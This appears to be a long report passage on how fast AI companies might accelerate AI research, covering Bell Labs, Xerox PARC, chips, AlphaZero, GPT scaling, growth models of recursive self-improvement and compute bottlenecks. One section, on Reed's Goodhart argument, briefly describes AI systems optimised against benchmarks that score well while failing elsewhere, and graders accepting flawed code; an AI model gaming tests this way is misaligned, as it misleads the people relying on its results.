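Bell had a captive market for much of what its researchers invented, but Xerox, the photocopier company, had none for the work of its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which opened in 1970. By 1973 PARC's researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could display pictures and windows. They connected Altos with Ethernet, a local network they invented, and printed their documents on laser printers, which Xerox had also developed.

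PARC is a better test of Hanson's UberTool than Engelbart's group was. It had plenty of money, and its researchers built computers for their own use, then used them to write software and design further machines. Xerox made well over a thousand of one model, the Alto. The researchers probably worked faster with these computers, but others made most of the profit. Xerox's commercial version, the Star, appeared in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation. Steve Jobs had seen the Alto in 1979, and in 1984 Apple released the Macintosh, which used many of the same ideas, for $2,495. PARC researchers also left to found 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment, and Adobe, which sold software for printing.

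Xerox did better with the laser printer, which earned it billions. A fast printer was similar to a photocopier, which the company already knew how to make and sell to large offices. In a survey of research on invention, Nelson (1959) observed that established firms often fail to see how profitable a radical invention could be, so people have to create new firms to exploit it, as with radio and the jet engine.

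An AI company has less trouble turning its research tools into products, because the model that helps its researchers write code is much the same as the one it sells to customers. But Xerox PARC shows that a laboratory can be years ahead and still fail to give its parent firm a lasting lead.

### Chips: steady progress from growing effort

Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* defines Moore's law as the observation that the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles every two years. Measured in doublings, the chip industry kept an acceleration factor of about 1 for decades.

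Keeping up that pace took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so their count also reflects spending on equipment. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on a draft of the study, puts the decline in research productivity at 6.8% a year. At that rate, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halves about every ten years. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the workforce of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years to achieve the most recent doubling.

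Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring chip progress in doublings. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors per unit of area as the first one did. It is not surprising that this takes more people. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than one did in 1970. The choice between these measures can make a slowdown look like a speedup, as can the choice between index points and time horizons for AI.

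The figures from Bloom and colleagues can also support a more optimistic view of self-improvement. Research effort rose 18-fold over four decades, or a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled more than 20 times in the same period, about five times for every doubling of effort. If the chips themselves had done the research, and their ability to do it had grown in line with their density, research effort would have grown much faster than the work got harder. But chips couldn't do the research, and progress also required increasingly expensive factories. Whether AI software offers similar returns is a question for growth models.

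This effort was also spread across many firms. Intel, Texas Instruments, Samsung and many others did the research, while specialist suppliers built the machines.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's work on Go came much closer to a sudden leap. In October 2015 its program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and DeepMind's researchers wrote that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. The project had taken about two years. Ten years of expected progress in two would be an acceleration factor of about 5. That estimate is based on a forecast rather than a measured rate of progress, and it doesn't account for DeepMind's unusually heavy spending.

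DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Two months later, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training.

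AlphaZero improves through a feedback loop. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses the suggestions to look several moves ahead and find better moves than the network would pick alone. The network then trains to imitate the search's choices and to predict the results of the games. The better network improves the search, and the cycle repeats without anyone having to supply new examples.

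DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess quickly because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator. A computer can play a complete game in a moment, and the rules determine the result unambiguously. DeepMind used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate 44 million games in nine hours. Research on language models has no comparable simulator, since a firm has to train a model to find out whether a new method works.

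Even with a perfect simulator, AlphaZero's playing strength at chess climbed steeply for a few hours and then hardly rose for the rest of the training run. Self-play also did not change the learning method, which people had designed. They took more than two years to get from AlphaGo's first win to AlphaZero. The four hours often quoted for AlphaZero cover only training, and a fair measure of a firm's speed should also include the research.

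### The transformer and the GPT models

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Many laboratories could have afforded that, so the company's size can't have been essential to the discovery, although Google had an unusual number of people working on such problems.

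Google published the transformer design, and a year later OpenAI used it in the first GPT model. Google's case somewhat resembles Xerox's, because it had conversational models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but was slow to offer them to the public. By 2023 all eight of the transformer's inventors had left Google, most of them for start-ups. However, Google had also made good use of the invention, such as in its search engine from 2019, and it had the chips and researchers to catch up later. A firm that misses the first opportunity may still be able to compete, especially when its rivals use the same published design.

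OpenAI's main contribution was to bet that larger models would perform better. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). GPT-3, released in mid-2020, had 175 billion and a very similar design. Between the two releases, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that a model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as model size, the amount of training text and computing power increase. A company can use such a curve to estimate what a large training run will achieve before paying for it. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

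OpenAI put its money and staff into language models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. OpenAI closed its robotics team, which had taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Six people wrote the GPT-2 paper and 31 wrote the GPT-3 paper, while the credits for GPT-4, released in March 2023, list more than 200. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train.

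The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 16 months, and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took almost three years. The first step was faster partly because OpenAI had been spending so little. A firm can speed up a lot by moving its people and chips from many projects to one, but only once. After that it needs new money and new chips, and another hundredfold increase in computing power costs far more than the last. Once rivals could see that the approach worked, they took only about a year to match GPT-4.

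### Firm size and the yield of research

Bell Labs, PARC, DeepMind and OpenAI are famous because they achieved something remarkable. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* notes that Bell Labs is so prominent that it tends to dominate discussions of industrial research. Hardly anyone writes the history of a large laboratory that spent heavily and found little. The famous cases therefore show roughly the best a large firm can hope for, and studies of many ordinary firms better show how a firm's size usually affects its research.

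Within an industry, spending on research rises roughly in proportion to a firm's size, but larger firms get fewer patents and innovations for each dollar they spend. Many economists had taken this as a sign that large firms do research badly before Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper addressed both facts in *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996).

Cohen and Klepper had another explanation, which they called cost spreading. Suppose a research project costs $3 million and will save $1 on every unit a firm makes. A firm that makes 10 million units would save $10 million, so it should go ahead. A firm that makes one million units would lose $2 million, so it should decline. The larger firm does all the projects that are worthwhile for the smaller one and some less productive ones, so its average yield is lower even if it manages every project equally well. Cohen and Klepper assumed that a firm profits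 from an innovation mainly through its own sales, and that one innovation won't make the firm grow very quickly.

The same logic applies to an AI company's computing bill. A method that cuts the bill by 10% is worth $1 billion a year to a firm that spends $10 billion on computing, and $100 million to one that spends $1 billion. The larger firm therefore has reason to try many more ideas, including unpromising ones. But if it is ten times the size and does ten times as much research, Cohen and Klepper's facts suggest that it will make fewer than ten times as many discoveries. Concentrating an industry's research in one company would then speed up progress less than the company's budget suggests, unless it avoids a lot of duplicated work. Their second assumption also holds less well in AI than in most industries, since a much better model can multiply a company's sales within a year.

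### Large teams and small ones

How a firm divides up its researchers may matter as much as how many it has. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they found that teams of three or fewer more often introduce new ideas, frequently by building on older, less popular work, while large teams more often develop recent, already prominent ideas.

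The finding depends on a measure called the disruption index. For any paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (N_F), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (N_B), and those that cite only its references (N_R). The index is then:

D = (N_F − N_B) ÷ (N_F + N_B + N_R)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references and 120 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.2. A score near +1 means later papers cite the new paper instead of the older work. A negative score means the papers that cite the new one mostly cite the older work too, as they would if the new paper had extended it.

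Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams have scored as more disruptive largely because they cite fewer references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it, which lowers the original paper's disruption score whatever it contributed. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. The papers behind Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, while comparable papers had 2.22.

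Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They give the example of a 1995 paper reporting an exotic state of matter in sodium, a few months after another group first produced it in rubidium. The paper clearly extended the earlier result, and the original index gives it −0.55. The new measure gives it +0.61, because most of its references are little-cited papers, which the measure counts as much as the famous one. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 score negative on the original index, and 106 of those score positive on the new measure.

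That is a serious problem for the new measure, but it doesn't fully restore the claim about small teams. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that papers by teams were still more likely than those by single authors to score in the lowest 5%. So large teams do more work that strongly develops existing ideas. They might also do more strongly disruptive work, since having more low scores doesn't imply having fewer high ones. The two groups also disagree on whether the original index falls as reference lists get longer.

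The AI cases fit neither side neatly. The transformer displaced earlier designs, yet the eight people who developed it count as a large team by the standard of Wu, Wang and Evans. GPT-4 is a much clearer example of a large group developing an existing idea. A big company can contain many small teams, so these results bear more on how a firm should organise its research than on how large it should be.

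### Researchers who could not be copied

All these laboratories had to recruit people to grow. Bell Labs already employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers in 1950, so it could not have grown a hundredfold however much it paid. The chip industry took four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold, and universities had to train many of the people first. A company whose AI could do a researcher's job could start another thousand copies as soon as it had the chips to run them. The history of corporate research doesn't show what would happen then, so Bell Labs' record is not a reliable upper limit.

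The earlier cases suggest two ways that copies of an AI system might disappoint. The copies would compete for the same experiment compute, and adding more of them would not increase it, much as hiring more engineers would not have brought Xerox more customers for the Star. They would also tend to share the same blind spots. Before 1946, semiconductor researchers in several laboratories ignored the less numerous charge carriers, and a thousand copies of any one researcher might well have done the same.

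## Growth models of a firm whose AI improves its own AI

Economists have adapted a standard model of innovation to study whether progress would keep accelerating at a firm that could copy its researchers. The answer depends mostly on whether one parameter in the model is above or below 1, and nobody has measured it well.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe how research makes an economy more productive. Applied to AI, it is:

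rate of software improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the firm's software, and L is the amount of research labour. The full equation also has a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. It is usually lower, because people duplicate work or wait for one another's results. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the staff raises output by about 50%.

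The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed staff and a β above 0, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Steady growth therefore needs more and more researchers, as it did in chip-making. The returns parameter r, equal to λ ÷ β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For chip density, r was about 5.

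Now suppose AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, a firm whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and growth speeds up. Growth fades if r is below 1 and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

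Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 1, that is about 0.87 times as long when r is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes three months, the later ones go as follows:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | 2.6 months | 3 months | 3.4 months |
| Third | 2.3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
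| Sixth | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh | 3 weeks | 3 months | 12 months |

At r = 1.2 the doubling times add up to about 23 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Real software must have some limit, so r has to fall below 1 before then.

r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but β also affects how sharply. With an r of 1.2 and a β of 0.25, each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long as the last, so the firm needs 20 doublings to halve its doubling time, compared with five if β is 1. Two firms with the same r could therefore accelerate at very different rates, and the acceleration might be hard to notice in the firm with the lower β.

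### Estimates of r from other software

Nobody can observe r for AI researchers that don't exist yet, but economists can estimate it for human researchers by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects such estimates. Most come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

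| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight because it is closest to modern AI, but the 90% range for its r is 0.8 to 2.4. Their very rough estimate for algorithms in general is an r of 4, because the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

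These figures need adjusting to describe a firm run by AI. Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains, and better software makes AI more capable as well as more efficient. Eth and Davidson think each of these could as much as double r, so they put r at 1 to 4. But because researchers' computing power was also growing rapidly in the years studied, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a firm with a fixed stock of chips.

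The middle of that range is about 1, and the adjustments are larger than the distance between most of the original estimates and 1. Eth and Davidson think self-sustaining acceleration is fairly likely but say they can't be confident either way, and their data can't support a stronger conclusion.

Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a year. Suppose full automation has cut the doubling time for software efficiency to one month, r is 0.7, and nothing is lost from working in parallel. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet the software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from more hardware. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than a week.

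Long training runs are an obstacle to doublings that short. Eth and Davidson reply that a firm could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, it could make its runs a third as long and still train with ten times as much effective compute. Using gains this way would make the acceleration more gradual but would not necessarily prevent it.

### How many years of progress in one?

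Davidson's earlier model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), covered much more than one firm's software, including growing investment in chips, research on better hardware, and AI that gradually took over more of the work. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years.

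Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, focuses on the firm after full automation. In the model, the firm replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. The firm's computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice.

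Davidson and Houlden add experiment compute to Jones's equation. In their central case, research input equals the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, so doubling AI labour alone raises research input by only 41%. This assumes that labour can partly replace experiment compute, which other researchers dispute. They then simulate the firm's progress many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from chosen ranges.

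One of these quantities is the initial speed-up in software progress. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a factor of about 15, the product of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 for having them think 30 times as fast. The extra speed helps more because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. In a survey, five AI researchers given the same description of the AI guessed that overall progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert that average to 10 for software, since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. They chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easy improvements.

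They built up their central value for r in steps, starting from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition:

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after training add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines to design for | 1.7 |
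| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r. Small machine-learning experiments gave a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity gave 2.5. Using 1.7 and changing nothing else would lower the final figure to about 1, which is the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allow for a lot of error by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The last major quantity in the model, and the most speculative, is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The estimate starts from an AI that takes about 10^28 operations to train, compared with an estimated 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, or anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold given the uncertainty. Better data, and learning methods unlike the brain's, might add another four to ten factors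 of ten, for a total of six to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that total equals six to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as the software approaches its limit. In the central case, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, after a little under two years' worth of progress. The firm's progress slows from then on, though it started so fast that it may still be far above its old pace.

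The simulations gave these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Once AI has taken over the research, an acceleration factor of at least 3, sustained for a year, is therefore slightly more likely than not. The chance of a factor of 10 is less than one in five. Davidson and Houlden rule out a factor of 30 unless a radically new approach to AI appears.

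The one-year results depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. To make three years of overall progress in one year, a firm needs software progress to be six times as fast. To make ten, it needs 20 times. The assumed range for the speed-up gives those speeds a 60% and a 17% chance before any feedback occurs, almost the same as the model's results of 57% and 18%. Over a year, then, the runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out the runs in which it fades.

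Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Making three years of progress in four months takes an 18-fold speed-up. The chance of a speed-up that large at the start is 21%, but the chance of making that much progress is 41% in the model, which includes feedback. So the self-improvement loop mainly makes a short, very fast burst more likely.

Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. Allowing for the time to retrain each new model barely changed the results. Having AI speed up research gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%, though this version also used a higher r and more distant limits. Neither the main model nor the variations include purchases of new chips after full automation, which would make progress faster. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact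 numbers.

### A threshold for present-day AI

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already helps research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. Their approach doesn't require full automation.

They follow a loop in which better software produces more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. An elasticity measures each link: the percentage by which the result rises when the cause rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities, so one weak link can keep the loop weak however strong the others are. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

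return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, r, from growth rates. They assume that software efficiency triples each year. Staff and experiment compute have also roughly tripled each year, so r is 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, or about seven points when it triples. They assume that tripling software efficiency has the same effect as tripling compute.

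Tripling research effort therefore eventually triples efficiency, which raises the index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort again, so each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15%, continuously compounded. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

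Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much a point is worth, so they make a rough estimate. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume it gave engineers no uplift, because studies at the time had not clearly shown any. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey the company published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

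The estimate relies on employees' beliefs about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also combines a survey about one model with another model's score. Labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold increase in people's work would raise total research effort less than fourfold. These weaknesses suggest that the true average is below 9%.

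But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the fourfold gain had come entirely from the last nine points, each would have been worth about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. But a tenfold rate fits poorly with the index. Together with growth in training compute, it would raise the index by more than 20 points a year, while a threefold rate would give about 14 to 16, and the frontier has risen by 14. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going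 to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

A second method leads to a similar conclusion. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. To meet the 15% threshold, a firm would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

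The calculation leaves out money. A firm with better models can earn more, buy more chips and train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this commercial loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold when neither does alone. They consider it obvious that such effects already occur inside AI firms, but expect commercial loops to work more slowly. Investors, not customers, still provide most of the money that AI companies spend.

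### Fast progress without self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches almost the same condition with a separate model. He calculates a reproduction number, which works like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

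Suppose a small increase in capability makes research 20% more productive, and three-quarters of that gain carries through training and testing to the next model. If research has meanwhile become 10% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5, so each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If research had instead become 20% harder, the number would be 0.75 and successive improvements would shrink.

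The firm's basic pace does not appear in this formula. Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but, in the simplest version of the model, leaves the reproduction number the same. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification. Ordinary progress doesn't rule it out either, because a firm that has only just crossed the threshold may look ordinary for some time.

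Burtsev also finds that development time limits how fast the effect can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.5, an extra improvement can grow by at most 50% per cycle, however many researchers the firm has. With three-month cycles, that is at most about fivefold growth a year. To grow faster, a firm has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

An industry could enter self-amplifying growth even if no single firm could do so alone. For example, if a one-unit improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at that company and 0.4 at the other, neither company can sustain the process by itself, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

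These models describe conditions under which progress would accelerate, but they cannot predict when that would happen. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts on the day AI takes over all research, whenever that may be. Burtsev says his scenarios aren't forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold can't be turned into a date without knowing how quickly the value of an index point is rising. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those figures, outsiders could check regularly whether a firm was approaching the threshold.

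### Narrow and broad capabilities

Most of these calculations treat capability as one quantity, as if AI that gets better at AI research also gets better at everything else. In part of their work, Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities have to feed back into research, so AI could rapidly get better at improving software while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace.

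The loop may be narrower still if AI can help with only part of its own development. Suppose a training process has two steps that each take 50 units of computation. If AI cuts one step to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI cuts that step to zero, the total can't fall below 50 until somebody improves the other one. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary "growth spurts" are very likely.

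Tom Reed, a podcast host who previously worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes the argument much further in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He thinks that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that excels at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. He argues that a firm that left its AI to improve itself against benchmarks would get systems that do brilliantly on the benchmarks but disappoint everywhere else.

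Reed argues that AI becomes good at tasks it can attempt many times, and that companies have no record of people doing most tasks. The internet contains plenty of code, which is the product of programming, but mainly descriptions and advice about closing an investment deal or negotiating with a militia. Reed compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. An algorithm that learns more from each example wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still need examples to learn from.

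Reed thinks simulated practice would not solve the problem either, because an AI inside a data centre couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Programming already has this problem. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Other tasks depend on what customers, voters or opponents will do, and Reed argues that this information doesn't exist until someone acts and they respond.

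Cunningham and colleagues accept that narrow progress may come first but think it could lead to broader gains. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a much better way of learning from a few examples, perhaps one that lets it keep learning while people use it. It could then pick up other skills on the job, as a new employee does. Reed anticipates this reply, but doubts that automated researchers could recognise the best such method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

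That answer seems too strong. Researchers could compare two learning methods without using the hardest problems in the economy, by testing both on unfamiliar games, programming languages or branches of mathematics, where a computer can check the results. The better method might not work for negotiation, but the test would provide some information. Reed is more convincing when he says that AI would still need real experience to become expert at such work, which takes time even for a fast learner.

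His objection also applies best to a firm that uses its AI only internally. Large AI companies sell their models to businesses in many industries, and some of those customers may share information about what worked. Reed agrees that companies can learn this way, but he expects it to be slow and expensive. In that case, the firm's progress outside programming and mathematics would depend on how quickly its customers adopted the models and reported their results, and adding more AI researchers would do little to speed it up.

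## Whether a fixed stock of computing power caps the speed

The main objection to very fast self-improvement is that a firm could copy AI researchers faster than it could add the chips needed to test their ideas. Past some point, extra researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for computing power. New ideas also get harder to find, so a firm with a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down even if it ran every experiment perfectly.

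A firm's stock of computing power can grow. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But in Davidson and Houlden's model, a firm suddenly has 900 times as much research labour, and no firm can buy chips nearly that fast. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that demand for AI computing has outgrown supply. After falling for years, rents for the H100, a four-year-old Nvidia chip, have begun to rise sharply.

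### Where a leading company's chips go

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers. For 2024, it estimates about $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for serving customers, based on figures OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers, but calls these figures somewhat speculative.

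Only a small part of R&D computing produces the models that companies release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their spending when they went public, and final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of their R&D compute spending, respectively.

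If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training computing power in 2025, they used roughly 5% of the company's total, and other research used 45%. A firm with that split couldn't free many chips for experiments by cancelling its final runs. Turning away every customer would roughly double the computing power available for research, but the firm could do this only once and would lose income that helps pay for chips. Its AI workers also need chips, so each extra copy leaves slightly fewer for the experiments it is supposed to run.

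### A production function with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For research labour L and experiment compute C, with equal weight on each, it is:

research speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Set today's labour, compute and research speed all to 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the function simplifies to:

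research speed = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ L + ½ ÷ C)

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is 0.5, work speeds up like a job that is half thinking and half waiting for computers. Ten times as much labour cuts the thinking time to a tenth but leaves the waiting time unchanged, so the job takes 55% as long and goes 1.8 times as fast. Unlimited labour eliminates the thinking time but only doubles the speed. With computing power fixed, the maximum speedup for any σ below 1 is 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). There is no maximum if σ is 1 or above.

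| Elasticity (σ) | Labour ×2 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation used the row for 1. Sceptics have pointed to an estimate of 0.7, which comes from American manufacturing.

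The table covers only software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. If so, a firm that stopped adding chips would lose the other half, and it would have to double its software speed just to return to the recent overall pace, an acceleration factor of 1. Software progress five times as fast would give a factor of 2.5.

Equal weights are a convenience, and they may overstate labour's importance. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on other expenses, including all its staff. If the weights followed that spending, compute would get about 0.6, and the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.7 would drop from 5 to a little over 3.

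The elasticity is so hard to measure because its value makes little difference when labour only doubles. In the column for doubled labour, research goes between 1.33 and 1.46 times as fast, whichever row is right. Anyone with data on changes of that size could easily mistake a hard ceiling for no ceiling.

### What the companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data from AI companies instead of factories. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

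Their method relies on prices. A company that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on the elasticity:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. With an elasticity of 2, the company would use four times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only 41% more, because it can't do much with extra computing power unless it also has people to direct it.

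Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, mainly DeepMind's, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced computing at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using at the time. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose even more steeply. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means labour can replace compute quite easily.

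Their second version accounts for the growing size of leading models. If a firm has to test ideas at close to full scale, the number of tests it can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute for a training run. When both grow tenfold, the firm can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they increase the effective compute for research and for the training run equally.

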